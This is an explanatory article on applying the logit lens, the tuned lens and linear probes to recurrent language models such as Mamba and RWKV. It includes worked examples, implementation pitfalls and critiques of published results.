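# Logit lens, tuned lens and linear probes on recurrent language models

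## Recurrent language models and the vectors that can be read from them

A recurrent language model carries a fixed-size array of numbers, its recurrent state, from one token to the next. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are the main current families. Most large language models are instead transformers, which keep a separate record of every earlier token and draw on all of these records at each step. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the linear probe are three methods for reading the intermediate vectors a model produces as it processes text. The two lenses convert a vector into a guess at the next token, while a linear probe uses it to answer a question the researcher has chosen. Researchers developed the lenses on transformers. Linear probes are older, and early work applied them to image classifiers, among other networks. Recurrent models have most of the same vectors as transformers, plus the recurrent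 state, which has no fixed-size counterpart in a transformer.

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, both kinds of model give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Recurrent models need less computation and memory than transformers to process long texts. A transformer's attention mechanism compares each token with every earlier one, so the computation needed for training grows with the square of the text's length. Generation also requires a store of past "keys" and "values" (the KV cache) that grows with every token. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, explain that attention does not compress the context, whereas a recurrent model compresses it into a finite state. This makes the recurrent model more efficient,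 but its performance is limited by what that state retains. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling*, cite a cache of 9 GB for Jamba-1.5, a hybrid of Mamba and attention layers, at a context of 256K tokens, against 80 GB for a 70-billion-parameter transformer of comparable class. The same survey concludes that attention keeps an advantage on tasks that depend on exact retrieval from the text.

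Several recurrent language models share their training data with transformers, which makes fair comparisons possible. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, trained their Mamba-2 on the Pile, a large public text collection also used to train the Pythia transformers. They report that the 2.7-billion-parameter version outperforms both Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B on standard evaluations. A matched transformer is one of similar size trained on the same data. It is the best control for an interpretability result because the training data can't explain any difference in how a method behaves on the two models.

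Looped transformers such as Huginn-3.5B are recurrent in another sense, because they pass the same token repeatedly through the same layers. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines Huginn-3.5B.

### The residual stream

At every token position the model holds a vector, the residual stream, written $x$. It starts as the embedding of the token, a list of numbers that the model looks up in a table. Each layer then computes an update and adds it:

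$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

Here $l$ is the layer index and $F_l$ is everything that layer $l$ computes. The notation doesn't show that $F_l$ at a given position also depends on earlier positions, through the mixer, which is the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens.

Modern layers are pre-normalised, which means that each layer first rescales a copy of its input to a standard size. The rescaling doesn't change the stream itself. Mamba uses RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

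Applying the equation layer after layer gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} F_l(x_l)$$

so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of all the layers' updates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, treat this additive structure as central to the analysis of transformers. One consequence is purely mechanical. Every intermediate $x_l$ has the same width as the final vector, so anyone can put it through the final normalisation and $W_U$ and get a distribution over tokens.

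Whether that distribution means anything is a further matter. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, rely on a view known as iterative inference, on which each layer makes a small correction to a latent prediction of the next token. The equation permits this and does not guarantee it. A layer could just as well write numbers that only later layers use and that look like noise to $W_U$. So the view needs evidence from each architecture. What Paulo and colleagues do establish by argument is that the lens methods depend, conceptually, on pre-normalised residual layers and on nothing else about the transformer. (The original transformer of 2017 normalised after the addition, and they consider it unclear whether the view fits that design.)

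Transformers, Mamba and RWKV all have this form and differ mainly in their mixer. A transformer layer uses attention as its mixer, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that works on each position separately. An RWKV layer also has two parts, a "time mixing" module in place of attention and a "channel mixing" module with a role like the MLP's. Mamba merges the two parts into one block and repeats that block throughout.

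This merging affects how layers compare between Mamba models and transformers. At the expansion factor of 2 that *Mamba* uses throughout, two Mamba blocks have about as many parameters as one transformer layer. A Mamba model therefore has roughly twice as many layers as a transformer of the same size and width, so its layer 20 corresponds in relative depth to about layer 10 of the transformer. Paulo and colleagues plot their lens results against the layer number divided by the total number of layers, which is the sensible way to compare the models.

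### How the state carries earlier tokens

The recurrent models in question all update their state $S$ by some version of one rule. In words, the new state is the old state times a decay, plus a value times a key, and the output is the state times a query. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Speed Always Wins*, a survey of efficient architectures, use a notation of this kind for the whole family:

$$S_t = a_t\,S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\,q_t$$

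The subscript $t$ is the token position. The layer computes the value $v_t$, the key $k_t$ and the query $q_t$ from the current token's vector. The value is the content to store, and the key determines how that content spreads over the columns of the state. The matrix $v_t k_t^{\top}$ contains the product of each number in $v_t$ with each number in $k_t$. The decay $a_t$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the previous state.

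For example, suppose a state has one row, two columns and a decay of 0.9. The first token writes the value 3 under the key (1, 0), which makes the state (3, 0). The second writes 5 under the key (0, 1), which makes the state (2.7, 5). A query of (1, 0) now returns 2.7. The 5 is in the state but doesn't affect the output at this position, though a later token with a different query could retrieve it.

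The main reason to distinguish the state $S$ from the residual stream $x$ is that the state may hold much that no query has retrieved yet. The residual stream at a position receives from the state only what the query at that position retrieved, so failing to find a fact in $x$ does not show that it is missing from $S$.

Written out over all earlier tokens, the output is

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (a_t a_{t-1}\cdots a_{i+1})\,(k_i \cdot q_t)\,v_i$$

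where the product of decays is 1 for the current token. This is a weighted sum of past values, as attention's output is. Dao and Gu work out the correspondence in detail for Mamba-2 and name two differences from ordinary attention: the softmax over the weights is gone, and each weight has an extra factor made of decays, which controls how far information travels. They suggest viewing this factor as a replacement for positional embeddings, with which a transformer marks the order of its tokens. For someone who wants to read the memory there is a third difference. A transformer keeps each $k_i$ and $v_i$ as a separate entry, so one can inspect what it stored for the fifth token. A recurrent model has added all of them into one array, and nothing in the array marks which token contributed what.

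The rule is linear in $S$ so that a GPU can compute many positions in parallel during training, which is possible because linear steps combine associatively. Older recurrent networks applied a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which forced training to proceed one token at a time.

### How each architecture fills in the rule

In Mamba, every channel of the mixer has its own row of the state. Danielle and Paulo, in an introductory post on the Alignment Forum, go through the step in detail. Call the vector that enters the state-space model $u_t$. Learned linear maps turn $u_t$ into a key $B_t$ and a query $C_t$, which all channels share, and into a positive step size $\Delta_{t,e}$ for each channel $e$. For channel $e$ and column $n$ the update is then

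$$S_t[e,n] = \exp(\Delta_{t,e}A_{e,n})\,S_{t-1}[e,n] + \Delta_{t,e}\,u_{t,e}\,B_{t,n}$$

The numbers $A_{e,n}$ are learned and always negative, which keeps the decay between 0 and 1. A large step size erases more of the old content and writes more of the new, and a step size near zero leaves the row almost unchanged. To read out, the layer multiplies each row by $C_t$, sums the result, and adds a share of $u_{t,e}$ that never passes through the state. Because the step size, the key and the query all depend on the current token, the model can store some tokens and pass over others, and this is what the word "selective" means in "selective state-space model". In the simplest case, with one column per channel and fixed $A$ and $B$, *Mamba* proves that the update reduces to $(1-g_t)S_{t-1} + g_t u_t$, the gate of a classical recurrent network. (The notation of Sun and colleagues, with one decay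 per column, is a simplification here. Each channel in fact has its own decay rates.)

Mamba-2 reduces the decay to a single number per head, a group of typically 64 or 128 channels. This makes the model slightly less expressive but faster, because the simpler rule can run on the matrix-multiplication units of modern hardware. Dao and Gu use part of the speedup to make the state much larger. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba-2 learns simple random processes from its context, describes the model's steps as a short local memory over the latest tokens, then a linear state update with input-dependent decay, then a readout that an input-dependent term rescales before the final projection.

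RWKV-4 has a vector where the other models have a matrix. It multiplies keys and values entry by entry, so each channel keeps its own running total, with a learned decay rate that does not change with the token. *Mamba* describes this mechanism as the ratio of two recurrences. RWKV-4 also has a "token shift", which blends the previous token's input into the current one.

RWKV-5 replaces the vector with a matrix for each of several heads, using the full $v_t k_t^{\top}$ product. Sun and colleagues attribute the matrix to version 6, but Paulo and colleagues place it in version 5. The second account is probably right, because Paulo and colleagues worked with both versions 4 and 5 and name the state as the main difference between them. RWKV-6 makes the decay depend on the current token, with a separate rate for each column of the state. RWKV-7 also subtracts part of what the state already holds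 in a chosen key direction before it writes, so new content can replace old content instead of being added to it.

xLSTM is a revision of the LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the years before the transformer. Its mLSTM variant replaces the LSTM's vector of cell values with a matrix memory, and the gates of the older design carry over: the forget gate acts as the decay, and the input gate scales what the cell writes.

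### Where to read, and how large each vector is

A researcher can take readings from a recurrent layer at four places. For one layer of Mamba-2.8B at one token position, Danielle and Paulo report that the mixer has 5,120 channels and the state has 16 columns. The expansion factor is 2, so the residual stream is 2,560 wide.

| Place | Shape | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream $x$ | 2,560 | 2,560 |
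| Mixer output, before the gate and output projection | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Recurrent state $S$ | 5,120 × 16 | 81,920 |
| Convolution state | 5,120 × 4 | 20,480 |

The mixer output exists in two forms. It leaves the state-space model as a vector of 5,120 numbers. The layer then multiplies this vector by a gate computed from the same token and projects the result down to 2,560 numbers, which gives the update $F_l(x_l)$ that the layer adds to the stream.

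Each Mamba layer runs a short convolution before the state-space model, mixing the current token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. During generation, the model must store those recent inputs, which make up the convolution state. The table counts a buffer of four inputs, but three would be enough and would take 15,360 numbers. Information can pass between token positions through either the convolution or $S$. If a probe on the residual stream detects the previous word, the information may have come through the convolution without ever entering $S$.

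Each layer has its own state of 81,920 numbers, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Dao and Gu say Mamba-2's state can feasibly be at least eight times as large as Mamba's. The 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model has the same 5,120 channels but 128 columns instead of Mamba's 16, so its state has 655,360 numbers per layer, 256 times the width of its residual stream.

A transformer of width 2,560, with keys and values of the same width, adds 5,120 numbers per layer to its KV cache for every token. Mamba-2.8B's state in one layer is therefore as large as a transformer layer's cache after 16 tokens, and Mamba-2's is as large as the cache after 128. Mamba models have twice as many layers, which roughly doubles both figures for the whole model. These figures compare only storage, and how much text a state can hold in a usable form is an empirical question.

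The state is also harder to extract than the residual stream. Mamba's fast implementation computes $S$ in the GPU's small on-chip memory and writes only the outputs back to main memory, because the full set of states is 16 times as large as the mixer's input. An ordinary pass over a prompt therefore yields $x$ at every layer and position, but not $S$ at every position. Collecting the states requires running the model token by token or using slower code that keeps them. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a single layer of Mamba-2.8B produces about 82 million state values, compared with 2.6 million values in the residual stream.

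Barez and colleagues list questions that earlier work on transformers did not address, including how recurrent states store and update information. But existing methods apply to the residual stream with little change, because it has the same form in recurrent models and transformers.

### The three methods

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix to an intermediate vector:

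$$\text{LogitLens}(x_l) = \text{Norm}(x_l)\,W_U$$

The logit lens shows which token the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. By the residual equation, the final vector equals $x_l$ plus the later updates, and the lens sets those updates to zero. It requires no training. Its weakness, as Barez and colleagues point out, is the assumption that an intermediate vector already has the format that the output step requires. Mamba's tied embeddings, where one matrix both embeds the input tokens and scores the output tokens, add another complication in the early layers.

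The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, places a trained affine map, the translator, in front of the logit lens, with a separate translator for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

The tuned lens shows how much of the model's final prediction can already be recovered from layer $l$ once a simple map has corrected for differences in format. Training keeps the model frozen and fits the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ so that the decoded distribution is as close as possible to the model's final one. The distributions that either the logit lens or the tuned lens decodes from successive layers at one position form a prediction trajectory. The tuned lens fits the final distribution better, but Barez and colleagues warn that a map trained to imitate the final output can skip intermediate steps that the model actually went through.

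A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains on vectors from a frozen model to predict a chosen property, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. It tests whether a weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover that property. For a yes-or-no property, the probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ from the vector $x$, and the simplest way to find $w$ is to subtract the average vector of the negative examples from the average vector of the positive ones. Unlike the lenses, a probe needs labelled examples, and its output need not be a token.

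Researchers often grade such probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples almost exactly backwards, so reversing the ranking would make it almost perfect. AUROC does not depend on the threshold between yes and no.

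A high AUROC shows that the vector contains the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues add that a low score does not prove the information is absent, since the model may encode it in a way that a linear probe cannot detect.

A probe accepts any list of numbers, so it works on all four places in the table. But a probe on the whole state of one Mamba-2.8B layer has 81,920 weights to fit, compared with 2,560 for a probe on the residual stream, which makes overfitting a serious concern with only a few hundred labelled examples. The lenses need a vector in the coordinates of the residual stream, which means $x$ itself or a layer's projected update. They cannot be applied directly to a state, because $W_U$ takes 2,560 numbers as input and the state has 5,120 × 16. Turning a state into tokens requires choosing a query, multiplying the state by it, and passing the result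 through the gate and the output projection, so the resulting tokens depend on the query as well as the state.

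## Applying the logit lens to Mamba

nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, first applied the logit lens to GPT-2, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019, and the results often made sense. Early layers gave nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the distribution was often close to the model's final one well before the last layer. The method carries over to Mamba almost unchanged, and the difficulties are in saving the right vector and in interpreting the early layers.

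### Setting the remaining updates to zero

Let $x_l$ be the residual stream that enters layer $l$, in a model with layers numbered from 0 to $L-1$. The layers still to come each add an update, so the model's logits are

$$\text{logits} = \text{Norm}\Big(x_l + \sum_{l'=l}^{L-1} F_{l'}(x_{l'})\Big)\,W_U$$

This is exact for every $l$. Replacing the sum with zero gives the logit lens, $\text{Norm}(x_l)\,W_U$. At $l = L$ the sum is empty, so the lens returns the model's actual output. At $l = 0$ the lens decodes the current token's embedding.

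Setting the updates to zero is equivalent to deleting every remaining layer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) deleted one layer at a time from the transformer Pythia 6.9B. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other layer barely raised the perplexity. That is encouraging, but the lens can delete dozens of layers at once, which is a much larger change.

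Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. If the later layers add roughly the same nonzero vector whatever the text, the model can come to rely on it as a constant. The lens leaves that constant out, which biases its readings towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the decoded distributions over a large amount of text and comparing the average with that of the final layer. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) at most layers. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. So a token may come first in a lens reading because it ranks high at that layer in any context.

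The residual form alone doesn't guarantee meaningful readings, since a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing any information. GPT-2 doesn't do this, and nostalgebraist offers two reasons why. First, a layer in a residual network can easily leave its input unchanged. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one big one. The first reason also applies to Mamba, as does the second if the model was trained with weight decay.

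### The procedure

1. Run the model on a text and save $x_l$ at every layer and position of interest.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, with its learned weights, exactly once.
3. Multiply by $W_U$, and apply a softmax if probabilities are needed.
4. Record the top token, the rank of the right answer and the loss.

The second step is easy to get wrong. Skipping RMSNorm spoils the tokens' ranks as well as their probabilities, because its learned weights can change the order of the tokens, even though its division by a single number can't. It's also possible to apply RMSNorm twice, since some libraries return a last vector that has already been normalised. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a language model to avoid a word can backfire, checks for every prompt that the last layer's reading reproduces the model's actual output distribution. This check takes almost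 no extra computation and catches most mistakes in the first three steps.

The top token is the easiest of the three records to read, but the rank of the right answer also shows progress further down the list. For answers that take several tokens, *Semantic Gravity Wells* uses the first token, which works as long as no competing answer starts with the same token. A useful control is to track a wrong answer of the same kind. If "Paris" and "Berlin" rise together on a prompt about France, the prediction at that layer may be no more specific than "a European capital".

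The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true next token, averaged over ordinary text. It is the best of the three measures for comparing models. nostalgebraist mostly compared each layer's prediction with the model's final prediction instead of the true next token, which measures how early the prediction reaches its final form, whether or not it is correct.

### A worked example with tied embeddings

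Mamba's input and output embeddings are tied, so a token's logit is the dot product of its embedding with the normalised stream. For example, a three-word vocabulary could have the embeddings cat = (1, 0), sat = (0, 1) and mat = (−1, 0), with the learned weights in the normalisation all equal to 1.

The input "cat" starts the stream at (1, 0), which normalisation turns into (1.41, 0). The logits are then 1.41 for "cat", 0 for "sat" and −1.41 for "mat", so the lens decodes the embedding as the input word, "cat", with a probability of 77%. But the lens is supposed to give the next word, and "cat" rarely follows "cat" in ordinary text. If the next word is "sat", the loss is 2.4 bits, which is worse than the 1.6 bits from giving all three words equal probability.

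Suppose the first layer adds (−0.5, 1). The stream becomes (0.5, 1), "sat" rises to 59%, "cat" falls to 32%, and the loss drops to 0.75 bits. The update had to cancel part of "cat" as well as add "sat".

With separate matrices, the output vector for "sat" could be (1, 0), and the embedding of "cat" would then decode as "sat" before any layer had run. An untied model can therefore predict the next word from the current word alone using only its two matrices, while a tied model has to compute that prediction in its layers.

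In a real model with tied embeddings, a token's score against its own embedding is essentially the squared length of that embedding, so the input token normally ranks first at $l = 0$. Only a token with a longer embedding in a similar direction can outrank it.

### Which vector the code returns

Gu and Dao's reference implementation, the mamba_ssm package, passes the residual stream between blocks as two vectors that must be added to recover it. Skeptric's *Mamba Lanugage Model Inference*, a programming walkthrough, rebuilds the package's forward pass by hand. Each block takes two vectors and returns two, the final normalisation adds the last pair, and the rebuilt logits match the original ones exactly. A comment in a simplified implementation on Hugging Face gives the order of operations in the official blocks as add, normalise, mix. Layer $l$ therefore begins by summing the two vectors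 it receives, which yields $x_l$. It returns its mixer's output $F_l(x_l)$ and, separately, $x_l$. Their sum is the stream after the layer, $x_{l+1}$, which the code computes only when the next block starts.

The Mamba block in Hugging Face's Transformers library adds the residual to the mixer output and returns the sum, as does the corresponding code in MindNLP, a port of that library to another framework. vLLM, a program for serving models, passes the two vectors separately, as the reference package does. So the same analysis code can save different vectors depending on which library loaded the model.

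We can see the effect by adding a second layer to the example that makes a small correction of (0.2, −0.1). The correct stream after this layer is (0.7, 0.9).

| Vector saved after the second layer | Value | "cat" | "sat" | "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (correct) | (0.7, 0.9) | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Mixer output alone | (0.2, −0.1) | 81% | 12% | 6% |
| Old stream alone | (0.5, 1) | 32% | 59% | 9% |

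Decoding the mixer output alone gives a confident wrong answer, because normalisation scales even a minor correction to the same size as every other vector. Decoding a single layer's update can be worth doing, but it shows what the layer adds, not what the model would predict at that point. Saving the old stream alone does less harm, but every reading then belongs to the previous layer and the last layer's contribution is missing. This would be hard to notice in a plot of a deep model. The last-layer check exposes both errors.

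In the reference package, the simplest fix is to add the two vectors that each block returns. Skeptric's code keeps the residual in 32-bit precision, so it makes sense to do this addition in 32 bits too. Attaching a hook that copies the normalisation module's input whenever the module runs is less reliable, because the fast path merges addition and normalisation into one GPU operation and may never call the module.

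### Loss by layer in Mamba and RWKV-4

Paulo and colleagues applied the logit lens to Mamba 1.4B, RWKV-4 1.5B and the transformer Pythia 1.4B, all trained on the Pile. Mamba and RWKV-4 had similar losses in the later layers, but Mamba's was much higher in the early layers. They attribute this to Mamba's tied embeddings, which the other two models don't have. The conference version, *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025), repeats the comparison and the explanation.

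The text of the conference paper calls the plotted quantity perplexity, but the axis is labelled bits per byte, which is almost certainly correct. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token. Bits per byte is the total loss in bits divided by the length of the text in bytes, so models with different tokenisers can be compared. The axis goes up to 35, and a perplexity of 35 would be extraordinarily good for an untrained reading of the first layers, since guessing uniformly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a perplexity of about 50,000.

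A uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, or about 4 bits per byte at roughly four bytes per token. A scale up to 35 suggests that some early readings were far worse than a uniform guess, which is only possible if they put nearly all their probability on wrong tokens. One would expect such readings from a lens that keeps returning the current token with high confidence.

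Tied embeddings are a plausible cause, but the evidence is incomplete. RWKV-4 differs from Mamba in much besides tying, and Paulo and colleagues had no untied Mamba for comparison. Their example of early layers decoding as input tokens comes from a tuned lens on Mamba-130M, so it is only indirect evidence about the logit lens on the 1.4B model. They call the tied-embedding explanation a hypothesis in the preprint's appendix, where they discuss the tuned lens across model sizes.

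Results on transformers show that tying the embeddings doesn't by itself determine how early layers decode. GPT-2 ties its embeddings, yet *interpreting GPT* reports that its layers "almost never look like the input". The input token drops from first place after the first layer, though it often stays within the top few hundred or few thousand of about 50,000 tokens. In contrast, for BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, which also tie their embeddings, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens often returned the input token in more than half of the layers. Tying makes the input token the likely reading at $l = 0$, and how long it remains so depends on how quickly the layers overwrite it.

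*Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 Small, points to a possible reason for the quick change in GPT-2. It cites earlier findings that when later layers use information about the input token, they often depend more on the output of the first MLP than on the embedding. The first layer seems to re-encode the token in a different form. A Mamba block is about half the size of a transformer layer, so this re-encoding might take several blocks, but nobody appears to have tested this.

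Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, made a cleaner comparison for transformers, using tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After a linear alignment, the tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. This seems to be because about 70% of the gradient signal reaching the shared matrix early in training came from the output side. The matrix is therefore shaped mainly for prediction, and the early layers have to work with embeddings that are less suited to them. Even with trained translators, the tied model's distribution at the input layer was 9.2 bits from its final output, against 7.0 for the untied one. Each model was trained only once, and on a different version of the dataset, but the direction of the difference agrees with what Paulo and colleagues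 propose for Mamba. How much of Mamba's early loss comes from tying is still unknown.

### Shinde's study of a compressed Mamba-2

There are few logit-lens results on Mamba from 2025 and 2026. The most detailed are in *Density Field State Space Models* (Shinde, 2026), a paper mainly about compression. Shinde, an independent researcher, shrank Mamba-2 1.3B from 2.7 GB to 278 MB by reducing its main projection weights to one bit each and adding a small 8-bit correction. The compressed model was trained on 32 million tokens to imitate the original, and perplexity rose from 14.3 to 49.2. All the paper's experiments on internal vectors use this degraded model, which has 48 layers, a residual stream 2,048 wide and tied embeddings.

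The test material was a set of 445 factual prompts in 19 categories, such as capitals, currencies and physics. A simple classifier assigned each prompt to the category whose average vector was nearest, leaving the prompt itself out of the average. Shinde set its accuracy beside the tokens that came from multiplying the vectors by the unembedding matrix:

| Layer | Classifier accuracy | Tokens from the lens |
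|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | "is", "coordinate" |
| 3 | 94% | "dust", "undle" |
| 15 | 94% | "]^." |
| 27 | 100% | "located" |
| 33 | 98% | "located", "author", "symbol" |
| 47 | 100% | ")." |

At layer 3 the vectors separate the categories almost perfectly, but the lens gives nonsense. Shinde also decoded the difference between each category's average vector and the overall average. At layer 3 the results were "acerb" for capitals and "ismic" for writers. By layer 33 they were "located" and "situated" for capitals, "author" and "writer" for writers, and "blue" and "green" for colours.

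The ranks of the right answers follow a similar course. On "The capital of France is", the rank of "Paris" gets worse from the embedding through layer 11, improves quickly between layers 15 and 31, and stays between 2 and 5 from layer 35 to the end. Among the prompts Shinde tracked, only "Two plus two equals" had its answer reach first place, at layer 31. The uncompressed model doesn't rank "Paris" first either, so Shinde attributes the weak recall to the model's size rather than the compression.

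The last experiment changed the model's vectors instead of reading them. Shinde ran the capital prompt for two countries, say France and Germany, and at one layer replaced the vector at the last position of the France run with the one from the Germany run. The paper calls this vector of 2,048 numbers the "hidden state", but it is the residual stream, not the recurrent state. The France and Germany pair counted as flipped if the swap made "Berlin" more probable than "Paris". All 45 pairs of the ten countries flipped at layers 32 to 36.

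The flips are more safely read as showing by which layer the last position has received what it needs to favour one capital over another. They don't show where the model stores the link between country and capital, although Shinde takes them to locate its factual associations. A swap after the final layer would give the France run the entire Germany output, so late swaps have to work as long as the Germany run itself prefers "Berlin". The informative result is the earliest layer at which a swap succeeds. Before that layer, the remaining layers of the France run can still retrieve "France" from their own recurrent states, which the swap doesn't change. On this reading the swaps and the lens agree well, since "Paris" reaches its final range of ranks at about the same depth.

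The window's location is also less precise than it looks. Shinde reports a mean flip layer of 34 with a standard deviation of 2.0. Since the flips range from layer 32 to 36, the standard deviation can be that large only if nearly every pair flipped at exactly 32 or exactly 36. This would make sense if the experiment covered only every fourth layer. The flips changed the order of two unlikely tokens, with probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01.

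The classifier result has a more basic problem: the wording of the prompts partly reveals their categories. Every prompt about continents or currencies follows one template. Shinde compared the cosine similarity of vectors within a category to that between categories. At layer 2, similarity within the category was higher by 0.55 for continents but lower by 0.07 for physics, whose prompts vary in wording. Shinde concludes that the early classification is syntactic. If so, the classifier's 94% at layer 3 is mostly evidence that the model detects repeated phrases. A fairer test would use the same template for several categories or vary the templates within each category.

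Some of the readable words at layer 33 may simply be next-token predictions, which the lens is meant to return, rather than descriptions of the category. For example, "located" is a natural way to continue "The capital of France is".

### Do the early layers lie outside the vocabulary?

Shinde argues that the lens fails in the early layers because they work in an abstract space that is "fundamentally non-vocabulary-aligned", and rules out representational drift, the gradual change of coordinates from layer to layer. With tied embeddings, the residual stream can't be unaligned with the vocabulary at the very start, because it is a row of the same matrix that scores the output. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the lens at layer 1 gives "is", the prompt's last word, as we would expect if the input token were still strongly represented in the stream.

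Token frequency could also explain the reading of "is". *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most frequent tokens dominate the early-layer readings of transformers, and "is" is a very common word. Prompts that end in a rare word would distinguish between the two explanations.

Tied embeddings do not explain the layer 3 readings, "Dust" and "undle", which are neither the input nor a sensible continuation. The early layers may have cancelled most of the input token before a prediction has formed. Normalisation would then amplify whatever is left, as it does with the small correction in the worked example, and the reading would be close to arbitrary. Another possibility is drift, where layer 3 holds the same kind of information in different coordinates. An unadjusted lens would then give nonsense, while a classifier fitted to that layer would do well. Drift is consistent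 with Shinde's results, and ruling it out would require a trained translator, which the study doesn't include.

The decoded differences between averages don't show whether the input token is still present in the stream. Where prompts from different categories end in the same word, subtracting the overall average removes most of what they share, including that word, so the input token would be missing from these readings either way.

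Shinde also doesn't mention applying the final normalisation before the unembedding matrix, or checking the lens against the model's real output. If the learned normalisation weights were left out, some of the nonsense could be an artefact. The reading at layer 47 is a reason to suspect this, because ")." is a strange continuation for a factual sentence that stops at "is". The paper is also inconsistent about where readable layers begin. It says the vocabulary-aligned space starts at layer 15, but the lens still returns "]^." there.

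Early layers give nonsense readings in other models too. nostalgebraist found that some early readings in GPT-2 were unrelated words such as "Garland", and in the 28-layer model studied in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the target word has almost no probability before layer 22. nostalgebraist also plotted the rank of the input token at every layer of GPT-2. The same plot for an undamaged Mamba-2, on prompts ending in rare words, would show how long the input token persists in the residual stream and whether it has disappeared by layer 3.

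## Training a tuned lens and reading its prediction trajectories

Shinde's readings at layer 3 of a compressed Mamba-2 were nonsense. The vectors may have held no prediction yet, or they may have held one in coordinates that $W_U$ doesn't fit. A tuned lens can help separate these cases because its translator first converts the vector into the last layer's coordinates. Belrose and colleagues developed the method on transformers with up to 20 billion parameters, and Paulo and colleagues then trained tuned lenses on Mamba and RWKV-4.

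### Why an affine map helps

Vectors can shift, stretch and rotate between an early layer and the last one. The shift is the average update made by the later layers. The logit lens leaves it out, and a learned constant $b_l$ adds it back.

The stretch comes from a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the covariance matrix (a table of how each pair of coordinates varies together) from that layer on. After removing those two, Belrose and colleagues still found that covariance matrices were less alike the further apart the layers were, and that the last layer's matrix often differed sharply from the earlier ones. A learned matrix $A_l$ can shrink the outliers and turn the other directions towards the ones $W_U$ uses.

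Some Mamba models have even more lopsided vectors. Wang and Reid (2026) found in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* that a single coordinate holds about 85% of the squared length of the residual stream in the middle half of Mamba-2 2.7B. Without that coordinate, the others would come out of RMSNorm about 2.6 times as large, and the decoded distribution would be much sharper. In the original Mamba 2.8B, the largest coordinate holds only about 20%.

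In the three-word vocabulary from the logit-lens example, the embeddings were cat = (1, 0), sat = (0, 1) and mat = (−1, 0). If $A$ is a quarter turn anticlockwise and $b$ is zero, the translator moves "cat" onto "sat" and "sat" onto "mat", so the lens predicts the next word of "cat sat mat" directly from the current word's embedding. After "cat" it gives "sat" a probability of 67%, up from 19% without the translator.

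### Fitting the translators

Written out in full, the tuned lens at layer $l$ decodes the distribution

$$q_l = \text{softmax}\big(\text{Norm}(A_l x_l + b_l)\,W_U\big)$$

Let $p$ be the model's final distribution at the same position. Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$, and nothing else, to minimise the average over a text of

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q_l(v)}$$

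where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. If the model's final distribution after "cat" is 80% "sat" and 10% for each of the other words, the logit-lens reading is 1.5 bits away from it and the rotated reading 0.06 bits.

Belrose and colleagues trained the translators to match the model's own output rather than the true next token, so that training would not reward the translators for learning more about the text than the model has learned.

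| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | A slice of the model's validation data, in chunks of 2,048 tokens |
| Batch | 2¹⁸ (262,144) tokens |
| Steps | 250, or about 66 million tokens in all |
| Optimiser | SGD with Nesterov momentum, gradients clipped to a norm of 1 |
| Learning rate | 1.0, falling linearly |
| Starting point | The identity map, which makes the lens a logit lens |
| Weight decay | 0.001 |

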